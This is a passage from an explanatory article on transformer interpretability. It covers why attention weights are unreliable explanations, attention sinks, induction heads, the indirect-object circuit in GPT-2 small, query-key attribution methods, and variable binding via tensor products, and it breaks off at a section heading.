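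Part of the reason may be that both methods ignore the lengths of the value vectors and everything the MLPs do, and assume that exactly half of each vector comes from the residual stream. They also rank tokens without regard to the answer, so their scores alone don't separate evidence for an answer from evidence against it. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes that rollout estimates a token's contribution regardless of which class scores highest. In one of Abnar and Zuidema's sentences, rollout and flow highlighted both the singular subject, "article", and the plural "systems", which points to the wrong verb.

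In language models that generate text, rollout and flow also favour the earliest tokens, because the causal mask lets every position see them. Abnar and Zuidema warned of this and recommended correcting for the number of tokens each position can see. *AtMan* (2023), which presents a competing method, adapted rollout to such a model and tested how precisely it picked out the relevant text in a question-answering dataset. Rollout scored 23.1, compared with 73.7 for the new method. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) keeps the technique but uses "influence" only for what the multiplied matrices encode, not for what happens to the model's hidden states.

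### Different weights with the same output

Jain and Wallace searched for and found alternative attention weights that left a prediction almost unchanged. Brunner and colleagues proved that on long inputs, infinitely many sets of attention weights give a transformer head exactly the same output.

Suppose an attention head's value vectors have a single entry, equal to 1, 2 and 3 for three tokens. The weights 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 give an average of 2, and so do 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. The middle token goes from least attended to most attended, but the head's output stays the same, so the change has no effect on later layers.

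In general, stack the transformed vectors $f(x_j)$ of $n$ tokens into a matrix $T$, so that the head's output is $AT$. Each head's value vectors have only $d_v$ entries (64 in BERT), so $T$ has at most $d_v$ linearly independent rows. If $n > d_v$, there are non-zero changes $\tilde{A}$ to the weights that satisfy

$$\tilde{A}\,T = 0, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad (A + \tilde{A})\,T = A\,T$$

The new weights must also be non-negative and sum to 1. Fixing the sum removes one more dimension, so alternative weights generally exist when $n > d_v + 1$, which for BERT means at least 66 tokens. The exceptions are cases where nearly all the weight is already on one token. The running example has only thirteen tokens, too few for this argument to apply, but an ordinary paragraph is long enough.

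Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, objected that the proof covers only the second half of the head's computation. The head would also have to produce the alternative weights from queries and keys, which also have few entries, and this limits the patterns it can form. They concluded that the weights are closer to unique than Brunner and colleagues had claimed, but still not unique. Their remedy is to shorten the keys or lengthen the value vectors, which did not reduce accuracy on ten text-classification datasets.

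The objection matters when asking which patterns the head could have had, but less when explaining an output, because the later layers receive only $AT$ from this head. Any difference between two patterns that disappears in that product can't have affected the output.

For models that already exist, Brunner and colleagues suggest subtracting the part of the pattern that $T$ cancels out. They call the remainder effective attention. On Wikipedia passages, it matched the raw weights exactly up to 64 tokens and resembled them less as passages grew longer. It also lacked the raw weights' peak on BERT's separators in the middle layers, which agrees with the evidence from norms. But effective attention can be negative and need not sum to 1, so its values are no longer each token's share of the average. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a different projection that keeps the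 weights a probability distribution.

### Brackets that a model can match without looking for them

These alternatives all keep the rest of the model fixed. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, asked how much the patterns can differ among separate models that solve the same task. The models learned an artificial language of balanced brackets, in which "([])" is valid and "([)]" is not. The last unmatched open bracket determines which closing bracket may come next. An easily readable head would attend to exactly that bracket, and earlier researchers had seen heads that did.

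Wen and colleagues studied transformers with two layers, where the first layer passes on only each bracket's type and its depth of nesting. Write $u_i(b)$ for the vector that bracket $b$ adds at position $i$ in the second layer, before normalisation. They proved that a model which predicts optimally at every length must satisfy

$$u_i(\text{open}) + u_i(\text{close}) = 0$$

for every matched pair, provided that each bracket contributes something to begin with. The proof inserts more and more copies of a matched pair into the text. If the pair's two vectors didn't cancel, their sum would eventually swamp everything else, and the model would lose track of the unmatched bracket. Conversely, a model that satisfies the condition can solve the task if the MLP after the attention step is powerful enough.

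The condition doesn't require attending to the unmatched bracket. Even a head that gives every token the same weight can meet it if matching brackets have opposite value vectors. After "([]", the vectors for the square brackets cancel, leaving only the round bracket and its depth in the average for the MLP to use. Wen and colleagues confirmed that models with uniform attention could learn the language with over 99% accuracy. Such a model's attention heatmap is uniformly grey because all the structure is in the value vectors and the MLP.

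Training might still normally produce readable patterns, so the researchers trained two-layer models with one head on strings of fewer than 28 brackets. All the models reached at least 97% accuracy on similar strings, but most patterns did not pick out the last unmatched bracket. Across 40 random starting points, the average squared difference between two models' patterns was 2.20 or 2.27, depending on whether the models received position information, compared with 2.85 for purely random patterns. Holding the first layer's output fixed reduced the difference to 0.24 for one choice of encoding, so the starting point doesn't always matter this much.

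These trained models had not found the ideal algorithm, and they did far worse on strings of 400 to 500 brackets. An extra training term that encouraged matched pairs to cancel improved their accuracy at that length. The balance condition is thus a better measure of how well a model has learned the language than its heatmap is. Wen and colleagues had this measure only because they could work out in advance what a correct solution must look like, which nobody can do for English. They claim only that a head's pattern is insufficient evidence for the algorithm of the whole network, not that readable patterns never arise.

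### Attention sinks

Like the separators in BERT, the first token in today's language models often receives most of the attention, whatever that token is. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found that 46% of heads in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model gave the first token an average weight above 0.8. The share was 73% in the 70-billion-parameter model and 78% in the 405-billion-parameter model.

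The usual explanation is that a head's softmax weights must sum to 1, so a head that has nothing to add must still put its weight somewhere. One head in Gemma 7B becomes active when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the beginning-of-sequence token. In the example Barbero and colleagues studied, this token had the shortest value vector and the apostrophe had the longest. They argue that sinks keep a deep model from mixing its token representations until they are all alike. Consistent with this, the small models they trained on longer texts formed stronger sinks, while those trained on texts of 128 tokens formed almost none. They also changed one word in Gemma's input and found that the change spread much further when they had removed the beginning token. This result is harder to interpret, because removing a token that the model has always seen may disrupt it in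 other ways.

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that one simple task requires a sink. The model must output the average of the preceding tokens when a trigger appears and zero everywhere else. If a single-layer model gave ordinary tokens substantial weight where there is no trigger, their value vectors would have to be close to zero to keep the output at zero. But then the model couldn't return their average at the trigger, because it uses the same value matrix there. Where there is no trigger, nearly all the weight must therefore go to the beginning token. For deeper models, the proof guarantees only that at least one layer has a sink at some position. Models with ReLU attention, whose weights need not sum to 1, solved the task without a sink.

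*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) traces attention sinks to a few early MLPs that give certain tokens enormous activations. Normalisation then turns these tokens into nearly identical vectors, and some heads' queries match the resulting keys on any input. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) identifies three components behind that model's sink, and disrupting any one of them weakened, removed or moved the sink. Other models have sinks without these components, so no single mechanism seems to produce all sinks.

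Some sinks do contribute to a head's output. *Attention Sinks* (2025) reports that sinks at later positions tag the tokens that attend to them, and that the tags persist in deeper layers. *Contribution Weights* (2026) finds that even the first token is not passive, because its value vector points against those of other tokens. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) proves that if a head puts all its weight on a sink and outputs nothing, the sink's value vector must be zero. The two findings are compatible when other tokens get a little of the weight. If they get 0.1 of the weight and supply a vector of length 1, a sink with weight 0.9 and an opposite vector of length 0.11 cancels almost all of it. Measured by norm, the sink and the other tokens each contribute about 0.1, but together they add almost nothing.

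On a heatmap, a sink is easy to mistake for a meaningful link. Barbero and colleagues found that models trained without a beginning-of-sequence token use the first word as the sink. In the running example that word is "Ann", so an inactive head could appear to track whose city is in question. A sink also makes other links harder to see. If "Ann" gets 0.80 of the attention and "Rome" gets 0.18, the cell for "Rome" looks pale, even though it holds 90% of the attention that doesn't go to "Ann".

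The simplest correction is to drop the sink and rescale the remaining weights. *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026) recommends keeping only content tokens, which is feasible in its translation model because the sinks are language tags and punctuation. Dropping just the first token is less reliable in general, because *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) found that more sinks form in the middle layers across 11 model families. Rescaling can also hide how little a head takes from content tokens. A head that gives "Ann" 0.99 and "Rome" 0.009 ends up with the same 90% on "Rome" as the head above, although it took one-twentieth as much from that position.

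## Explaining a head by what it matches and what it moves

An attention pattern can still be part of a faithful explanation if researchers also work out what the head matches (its query-key circuit) and what it moves (its output-value circuit). They can then replace "the model wrote 'Rome' because this head attended to it" with the testable claim that the head matches a particular property of the two positions, copies the city it finds and so raises that city's logit. Induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, are the standard example.

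### Induction heads

Given the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", two heads in different layers can together produce "Sally".

1. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from "Sally" to the token just before it. Its output-value circuit adds to the residual stream at "Sally" the information that the previous token was "Aunt".
2. In the later layer, the induction head computes a query from the second "Aunt", which encodes the current token. The key at "Sally" now encodes the token before it. The two match, so "Sally" gets a large weight.
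3. The induction head's output-value circuit copies the token it attends to, which raises the logit of "Sally".

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains why induction takes two layers. Before the previous-token head acts, "Sally" and the second "Aunt" share no information that a query and a key could match. The induction head's heatmap shows a large weight from the second "Aunt" to "Sally", but it doesn't show what the earlier head wrote to produce that weight.

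The running example is harder because the word "in" comes before both "Rome" and "Oslo", so a head that matches only one preceding token scores the two cities equally. Matching "lives in" doesn't help either. Only a match on all of "Ann lives in" favors "Rome".

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) defines an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence, and its output must raise that token's logit. Because the tokens are random, a head can't meet this definition just by having memorised which words tend to go together.

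Olsson and colleagues also argued that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, which they defined as predicting tokens late in a text better than early ones. They studied 34 transformers. In every model with more than one layer, induction heads formed during a short period early in training, and in-context learning improved sharply at the same time. When they changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different point, the improvement happened at that point too. Ablating the heads in small models greatly reduced in-context learning, but they acknowledged that the evidence for large models was only correlational.

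Later ablations count against the broader claim, though not against the copying mechanism itself. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) reports that in-context learning depends mainly on function-vector heads, which encode the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate. Few of these are also induction heads, although they score fairly high on induction.

### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

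Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced a longer chain of heads in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. Across 100,000 such sentences, it scored the right name above the repeated one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

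They worked backwards from the output using path patching, a form of interchange intervention that changes only what one head passes to another head or to the logits without going through other heads. The replacement values came from sentences with three unrelated names. They first found the heads that directly affected the logits, then the heads that affected those heads' queries, and so on. They identified 26 heads in seven classes.

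| Class | Attends from → to | What it writes |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | "went" → first "John" | That "John" came just before |
| Duplicate-token heads | second "John" → first "John" | Where the name occurred before |
| Induction heads | second "John" → "went" | Where the name occurred before, and that it is a repeat |
| S-inhibition heads | final "to" → second "John" | A signal that lowers the name movers' attention to "John" |
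| Name movers | final "to" → "Mary" | More logit for "Mary" |
| Negative name movers | final "to" → "Mary" | Less logit for "Mary" |
| Backup name movers | final "to" → mostly names | More logit for the attended name, chiefly when the name movers are missing |

Name movers and negative name movers have similar attention patterns but opposite effects, so a reader can't tell them apart from a heatmap. Wang and colleagues separated them by passing the vectors at name positions through each head's output-value circuit alone and checking whether the same name came out among the top five tokens. This happened more than 95% of the time for the name movers, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The negative name movers reached 98% after the researchers flipped the circuit's sign.

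The induction heads attend from the second "John" to "went", which would ordinarily help the model predict "went". Here, the S-inhibition heads instead use the induction heads' output as a pointer to the first "John", and the name movers then avoid that position. Wang and colleagues left open how the pointer encodes a position. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, found that it mainly records whether the name came before or after "and". They changed the names and added filler text to shift their positions, but kept their order relative to "and". They then took the output of the two attention layers with induction heads from these altered prompts and patched it in, which preserved 93% of the logit difference, measured against setting that output to zero. Patching from prompts that changed only "and" to "alongside"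 preserved just 43%.

To measure how much of the behaviour the 26 heads explain, Wang and colleagues replaced every other head's output with its average over sentences with unrelated names. The logit difference fell by 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance. They call this faithfulness, but it measures only how closely the circuit matches the model's performance, not whether it describes what the model computed. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative name movers came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, although it leaves out heads that the model can use.

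They therefore added a completeness test, which removes the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and compares the resulting logit differences. These stayed close when they removed heads at random or one class at a time. When they searched for the most damaging sets, the gap reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The backup heads illustrate the difficulty. They took over when all the name movers were removed, so the logit difference fell by only 5%.

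The explanation correctly predicted an effect on new inputs. If the model relies on finding the repeated name, repeating both names should cause more errors. Adding the sentence "Mary had a good day" before the final clause raised the share of wrong choices from 0.7% to 23%. When the added sentence was about John instead, the share was 0.4%. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of such examples without the circuit. They also left most of the MLPs' role unexplained, and not all of the head classes appear in other models.

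### Why the head attended there

Saying that the name movers copied "Mary" doesn't explain why they attended to "Mary" instead of "John". In GPT-2 small, it took another round of interventions to find the S-inhibition heads, which help explain this. We can't answer this question with a method that takes the attention pattern as given.

Attribution graphs, introduced in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), had this limitation at first. They show how features contribute to one output. A feature here is a direction in a model's internal vectors that researchers can often label with a concept, such as "name of an aunt or uncle". The graphs hold each head's attention pattern fixed at its weights on the prompt, as in Elhage and colleagues' thought experiment, so that one feature's influence on another is linear. They therefore capture the output-value circuits but omit the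 query-key circuits.

In Claude Haiku 3.5, the graph for the "Aunt Sally" prompt has a strong edge from the "Sally" features to the "Sally" logit. This shows that the model wrote "Sally" because "Sally" was in the text, but it leaves out "Aunt", the word that makes "Sally" the right name to repeat. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter "B" in the list of options, without showing how the model selected the option with 1945. Ameisen and colleagues called their graphs essentially useless for many such prompts. *Progress on Attention*, an informal update by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues at the same company, also named the formation of attention patterns as the main open problem.

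### Writing a score as a sum of feature pairs

Kamath and colleagues addressed the problem in July 2025 with query-key attribution. They first trained sparse autoencoders, which approximate each residual-stream vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. If $f_m(i)$ is how active feature $m$ is at position $i$, and $g_m$ is its direction, then

$$x_i = \sum_m f_m(i)\,g_m + b + \varepsilon_i$$

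where $b$ is a constant and $\varepsilon_i$ is whatever the autoencoder failed to capture. Substituting this into the score for positions $i$ and $j$ gives

$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}}\Big(\sum_{m,n} f_m(i)\,f_n(j)\; g_m W_Q W_K^{\top} g_n^{\top} \;+\; \text{terms containing } b \text{ or } \varepsilon\Big)$$

Each term in the sum pairs one feature at the attending position with one feature at the attended position. Suppose a feature has activity 2 at the second "Aunt", another has activity 3 at "Sally", and the head's matrices, after scaling, give this pair a weight of 0.5. The pair then adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the score. A hundred active features at each position would produce 10,000 pairs, so researchers sort them by the size of their terms and read the largest.

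A companion measure, the head loading, estimates how much each head contributes to a link between two features in adjacent layers. For a source feature $m$ at position $j$ and a target feature $n$ at position $i$, it is

$$f_m(j)\,f_n(i)\,\big(g_m W_V W_O\, g_n^{\top}\big)\,a_{ij}$$

Here, $g_n$ comes from the later layer's dictionary. A head whose output-value circuit doesn't turn the source feature into the target feature gets no credit, whatever its weight.

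Kamath and colleagues applied both measures to "Aunt Sally" in Claude Haiku 3.5. The heads that carried "Sally" forward combined a general preference for names with a more specific match to names of aunts and uncles. A different group of heads had labelled "Sally" as the name of an aunt or uncle. These heads match first names with titles that precede names, so they attended from "Sally" back to the first "Aunt". This has the same structure as the induction mechanism above, but both steps match kinds of words and not just identical tokens.

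They checked this by removing the aunt-or-uncle feature from "Sally" only in the query-key circuits of the relevant heads. The model stopped predicting "Sally" and produced generic names for aunts instead. This is much stronger evidence than the list of feature pairs, because it changes the proposed reason for the attention while leaving the word available to copy. However, they had to intervene on roughly 3 to 10% of all heads. When they froze the other heads' patterns, they needed fewer than half as many, which suggests that heads in later layers had been compensating.

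The method explains an attention score but not the competition between tokens, so researchers must still check manually why the head did not attend elsewhere. The "Aunt Sally" analysis also ignored word order, which should matter when a text mentions several aunts. In the multiple-choice example, the method showed heads matching features for "correct answer", but the error terms hid how the model had determined that 1945 was correct.

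### A head that matches rhymes

A single prompt can be misleading about what a head usually does. HeadVis, which Luger and colleagues released in 2026, shows one head's patterns across many texts and breaks individual scores and outputs down into features. They used it to find a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". This couldn't be literal induction, because "gleam" had not occurred before.

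The largest feature pair matched an "ea" sound at the end of a line with a line break after an "ee" sound. This match was approximate, but the output-value circuit then copied the line break just as a literal induction head would have. Other heads matched words across languages, opposites, kinship terms such as "aunt" and "uncle", or the first items of two lists. Induction heads in early layers mostly copied after exact matches, while those in the middle layers matched more loosely.

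A highlighted line break looks uninformative on a heatmap. Reading both circuits gives a short explanation for it: the current line ends with the same sound as an earlier line, and a line break followed that earlier line.

### Tracing what caused a weight

Franco and Crovella took a different approach in *Pinpointing attention-causal communication in language models* (2025). Their method needs no trained dictionary of features, because it takes its directions from the head's own query-key matrix, using singular value decomposition:

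$$W_Q W_K^{\top} = \sum_r \sigma_r\,u_r w_r^{\top}, \qquad x_i W_Q W_K^{\top} x_j^{\top} = \sum_r \sigma_r\,(x_i u_r)(x_j w_r)$$

Each $u_r$ is a direction on the query side, $w_r$ is the direction on the key side that the head matches with it, and $\sigma_r$ is the strength of the match. Since the residual stream is the sum of earlier components' outputs, the method can also be used to find which components wrote along these directions. It searches for a small set of contributions without which the head would no longer attend to the token.

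*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) made the search more precise. It treats every combination of a component and a direction as a separate candidate, and removes candidates until the attention weight falls below a threshold. The earlier version used a linear approximation of attention, whereas the actual weight depends on how a position's score compares with the others in the softmax. On the indirect-object task in Gemma-2 2B, the average circuit shrank from 688 nodes to 87.

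Franco and colleagues then had a language model describe each signal and checked the descriptions against new text. They counted a signal as interpretable if its description fit text where the signal was strong better than it fit random text. By this lenient statistical criterion, 63% of signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B.

The traces also showed that one name mover in GPT-2 small, head 9 in layer 9, uses different cues to attend to the right name in different sentences. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", earlier heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and the name mover matches that mark. When the right name comes first, as in the "Mary and John" sentence, the head relies on more general cues about parallel structure. This fits Kissane and colleagues' finding about "and". In both cases the head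 attends to the right name and copies it, so its attention pattern and output would not reveal the difference.

A component can contribute to a score without causing the answer. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, also split scores by their upstream sources, without intervening on the model. On the indirect-object task, their method found that the S-inhibition heads influenced the name movers' queries more than other attention heads did, in agreement with Wang and colleagues. But it also gave high credit to components in GPT-2 small's first layer on every prompt, even those that did not involve the task. Chen and colleagues could recognise these components only by comparing the original prompts with matched ones that used three different names.

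### Heads with several functions, and functions with several heads

These explanations are simplest when a head does only one thing. Kissane and colleagues inspected all 144 heads in GPT-2 small and found only 14 whose ten most characteristic features were all closely related. They estimate that about 90% of the heads have at least two unrelated functions. Head 2 in layer 10, for example, both copies digits from earlier in a text and helps complete web addresses. They confirmed this by ablating each head in that layer in turn and found that removing head 2 did the most damage on both tasks.

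A head can still be explained by its two circuits, but each explanation applies only to one kind of input. Luger and colleagues found a fairly clean case in Claude Haiku 3.5, where one early head joins the parts of split words and of years, and attends between line breaks to help track line width. Its queries, keys and outputs form separate clusters for the three behaviours. Even here, individual examples were not enough to establish the rule. The model splits 1776 into "1" and "776", and judging by the feature pairs, the head seemed to link the parts of any year from 1000 to 1999. When the researchers tested the years one by one, it attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

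Luger and colleagues also found that another head, known for its role in answering multiple-choice questions, was active in sentiment classification and dialogue. The features involved differed each time, but the head's key matrix mapped several kinds of "relevant content" feature close together. Their best guess is that the head performs one general function, though they could not define that function precisely enough to test it across all texts.

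Conversely, several heads that appear to do the same thing may divide the work between them. GPT-2 small has two induction heads in layer 5. Kissane and colleagues found that head 5 responds to a single repeated token, while head 1 mostly responds only to two or more. When they replaced the earlier token of a longer match, so that only one matching token remained, head 1's average attention to the expected position fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5's was still 0.43.

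A function could also be spread across so many heads that none carries a recognisable part of it. Jermyn and colleagues looked for signs of this in an 18-layer model by training a replacement for an attention layer. When they restricted each feature to one head, the replacement usually needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy, and the features were harder to interpret. They presented these results as preliminary. About a year later, Luger and colleagues still had no confirmed example from a real language model of a behaviour that is hard to interpret in each head but clear in several heads together. If such cases are common, someone who examines heads one at a time could dismiss each one as noise and miss the function they perform together.

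## What variable binding is, and a transformer that learned it

A head that matches "Ann" and copies "Rome" does roughly what a computer does when it looks up the value of a variable. Whether this counts as variable binding depends on what the model does with other names, other cities and longer texts. Binding is a temporary link between a role or variable and its value in the current input, but that definition alone is too easy to satisfy. A model that had memorised "Ann lives in Rome" during training would also produce "Rome" after "Ann lives in", so the definition needs conditions that an experiment can check.

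### Four conditions for binding

1. Any value can fill any role. A model that handles "Ann lives in Rome" and "Bob lives in Oslo" should also handle "Ann lives in Oslo". Researchers can test this by keeping some pairs out of the training data.
2. The link can change. If the next text puts Ann in Oslo, the model must answer "Oslo" without retraining. If a later sentence of the same text says that she has moved, the new link must replace the old one.
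3. The same operation serves all values. The components that fetch "Rome" should also fetch "Oslo", which researchers can test by intervening on them in prompts with different cities.
4. Nearby bindings do not blur. Adding Bob and Oslo to the text should not change what the model retrieves for Ann. The test is to add more pairs, or pairs that are easier to confuse.

A memorised table fails the first condition. A head that always attends to the first city in the text can answer correctly about Ann in many new texts. But it fails the second condition if a later sentence says she has moved, and the fourth if Bob's sentence comes before hers. Accuracy on ordinary prompts may not reveal these failures.

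A conventional computer meets all four conditions. As Wu, Geiger and Millière explain in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025), its variables are memory addresses, so the same program can run on whatever values are stored there. A transformer has no such memory built in, so it has to learn a substitute.

### Making, storing and dereferencing

That job has three parts. When the model reads "Ann lives in Rome", it has to link Ann to Rome. It then has to store that link while it reads about Bob. At the final "Ann lives in", it has to dereference, which means using "Ann" to fetch "Rome".

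The attention weight of 0.88 from the final "in" to "Rome" reflects only dereferencing. A query about Ann can match the key at "Rome" only if the vector there already contains information about Ann. An earlier component must have written that information there, as the previous-token head wrote "Aunt" at the position of "Sally". The fetching head's pattern therefore doesn't show how the model linked Ann to Rome or how it stored that link. A model can also fail at only one part, for example by storing both links correctly but then fetching Bob's city for Ann.

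Logicians use "variable binding" in a different sense. In "for every x, if x lives in Rome, then x lives in Italy", the words "for every x" bind both later occurrences of x. They govern those occurrences without giving x a value, and replacing x with y throughout doesn't change the meaning. Linguists who work on formal semantics similarly say that "every student" binds "her" in "every student called her mother". A model might need the kind of link discussed here to interpret such a sentence, but evidence that it can retrieve Ann's city does not show that it can handle quantifiers.

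### The dispute over neural networks

Decades before transformers, researchers were arguing about whether neural networks can bind variables. In 1988, Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* compared two kinds of theory about the mind. Classical theories hold that thinking operates on structured symbols, much as a computer program does. Connectionist theories describe thinking as activity spreading through a network of simple units, with no structured expressions to store or retrieve.

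Fodor and Pylyshyn based their argument for the Classical side on systematicity. Anyone who can think that Ann loves Bob can also think that Bob loves Ann. Structured symbols explain this easily, because the same parts can swap roles. They concluded that the mind is not connectionist at the level where its states represent things, although a network might be the hardware on which a Classical system runs.

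*Systematicity redux* presents this challenge as a dilemma. If connectionism can't explain systematicity, it is inadequate as a theory of cognition, and if it explains systematicity by building a Classical system out of units, it offers no alternative to the Classical theory. Several researchers proposed networks in reply, but *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) notes that it was generally unclear whether these met the challenge. The second half of the dilemma matters less for transformers, because someone who wants to know how a language model finds Ann's city can accept a classical lookup as the answer if the model does implement one.

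### Binding by multiplying vectors

Smolensky (1990) proposed one of the replies in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*. In most networks of the time, each role had its own group of units. NETtalk, which learned to pronounce written English, had seven groups for seven neighbouring letters. These groups work like a computer's registers, and a network with seven of them can't store an eighth letter. Smolensky wanted both roles and values to be patterns of activity, so that all the links between them could share the same units.

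He represented each value, or filler, by a vector $f$ and each role by a vector $r$. To bind them, the network multiplies every entry of one by every entry of the other, which gives their tensor product, $f \otimes r$. To store several bindings, it adds the products together. Take $(3, 1)$ for Rome, $(2, 4)$ for Oslo, $(1, 0)$ for the role of Ann's city and $(0, 1)$ for Bob's:

$$T = f_{\text{Rome}} \otimes r_{\text{Ann}} + f_{\text{Oslo}} \otimes r_{\text{Bob}} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 2 \\ 1 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

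Multiplying $T$ by a role vector retrieves the filler. Ann's vector $(1, 0)$ gives the first column, $(3, 1)$, the vector for Rome, and Bob's gives $(2, 4)$, the vector for Oslo. Smolensky calls this step unbinding, and it corresponds to dereferencing.

The result is exact here because the two role vectors are at right angles. Suppose instead that Bob's vector is $(0.6, 0.8)$, which is closer to Ann's. The stored sum then changes, and asking for Ann's city gives

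$$T\,r_{\text{Ann}} = \begin{pmatrix} 4.2 & 1.6 \\ 3.4 & 3.2 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 4.2 \\ 3.4 \end{pmatrix} = f_{\text{Rome}} + 0.6\,f_{\text{Oslo}}$$

The network retrieves Rome with 0.6 of Oslo mixed in. Smolensky calls the unwanted part an intrusion, and for role vectors of equal length its size is the cosine of the angle between them. This measures the blurring that the fourth condition rules out. Multiplying $T$ instead by $(1, -0.75)$, which has a dot product of 1 with Ann's role vector and 0 with Bob's, removes the intrusion and gives exactly $(3, 1)$, the vector for Rome. Such a vector exists whenever the role vectors are linearly independent, but at most $n$ role vectors with $n$ entries can be independent.

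Beyond that number, bindings degrade gradually. For random role vectors with $N$ entries, Smolensky calculated that the expected total size of the intrusions reaches the size of the correct filler at about $\sqrt{\pi (N-1)/2} + 1$ bindings. That is about 11 bindings for 64 entries and 29 for 512. He considered the estimate very conservative, because intrusions with opposite signs partly cancel.

The choice of roles matters as much as the vectors. Suppose a network uses only two roles, "resident" and "city", and adds up the bindings for both sentences. It then stores two residents and two cities, so the sum would be the same if Ann lived in Oslo and Bob in Rome. Smolensky showed this with pairs of letters. Using "Ann's city" as a role avoids the problem because the role then identifies the person.

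He also distinguished how many bindings a network can make at once from how many it can maintain. People seem able to keep a whole scene in view while binding features to locations in only a small part of it at a time. In his design, making more bindings at once requires extra units, but the network can also make them one after another and let them accumulate.

### Reading attention as binding

A tensor product of two vectors with 500 entries has 250,000 entries. Vector symbolic architectures avoid this growth by using other operations, such as multiplying two vectors entry by entry, so the bound vector has no more entries than either original. *Attention as Binding* (Dhayalkar, 2026) interprets transformers as approximate versions of these architectures.

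On this reading, a head's keys are roles and its values are fillers. A query is a cue for the role whose filler the head retrieves. The attention weights perform "soft unbinding", retrieving a mixture of fillers, each weighted by how well its role matches the cue. The residual stream then adds up the results, much like a vector symbolic architecture, which stores many bindings in one sum.

The algebra supports part of this. If a network stored every pair of key $k_j$ and value $v_j$ as a sum of tensor products, reading it with a query $q$ would give

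$$\Big(\sum_j v_j \otimes k_j\Big)\,q = \sum_j (q \cdot k_j)\,v_j$$

An attention head computes the same dot products but applies a softmax to them before averaging the values. It also keeps each pair at its own position, so pairs can't interfere in storage as they do in Smolensky's sum, though they can still interfere when the head reads them.

Dhayalkar names three conditions under which attention comes closest to this kind of binding:

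- The keys are nearly at right angles to one another, which limits interference.
- The attention is sparse, so that each role retrieves a distinct filler.
- Normalisation keeps the geometry of the vectors consistent.

He accepts that real models meet these conditions only partly. Their keys overlap, many heads have several functions, attention is often spread widely, and mixing across layers obscures which value belongs to which role. He suggests that this interference could explain why language models confuse variables or contradict themselves across related questions. His argument is conceptual and includes no experiments, but he proposes measurements, such as how well a probe can recover a filler from its role as the number of stored bindings grows.

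Describing a head in the vocabulary of binding is weak evidence that it binds. Every attention head has queries, keys and values, so one can describe any head as unbinding a filler, even one that puts nearly all its weight on a sink. Only the conditions distinguish the heads that bind. The description also leaves out the step that links "Ann" to "Rome". A head computes the key and the value at "Rome" from the same vector, so the key can represent "Ann" and the value "Rome" only if that vector already carries information about both.

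### How close softmax comes to a discrete lookup

A computer's memory returns one value, whereas softmax gives every visible token some weight. How much this matters depends on the scores and on the number of items. Suppose one key matches the query and scores $s$, while the other $n - 1$ keys score 0. The matching item then gets a weight of

$$a = \frac{e^{s}}{e^{s} + n - 1}$$

| Items | Weight on the match when it scores 5 | Score needed for a weight of 0.99 |
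|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.99 | 4.6 |
| 20 | 0.89 | 7.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 11.5 |

With two items, a match score of 5 makes the head behave almost like a discrete lookup. With 1,000 items, a match with the same score gets only 0.13 of the weight, even though none of the other items match at all. The score needed for a nearly discrete lookup grows only with the logarithm of the number of items, so a head could learn a large enough score for any fixed length. But a score learned on short lists may be too small for long ones.

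Having similar keys lowers the weight on the match more than having many keys does. Even with only two items in the list, the weight falls to 0.73 if the other key scores 4 instead of 0, which is why Dhayalkar's first condition matters.

A diluted lookup can still give the right answer. In the list of 1,000, each of the other entries gets less than 0.001 of the weight. If all the values are different, the right one still contributes over a hundred times as much as any other. If the other entries' values are spread evenly over ten digits, the right digit gets about 0.22 of the weight in total and every other digit about 0.09. A later MLP or the final softmax could amplify that lead, although the margin for error would be smaller. We therefore can't tell from the attention pattern alone whether bindings blur in practice.

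### Training a transformer to follow assignments

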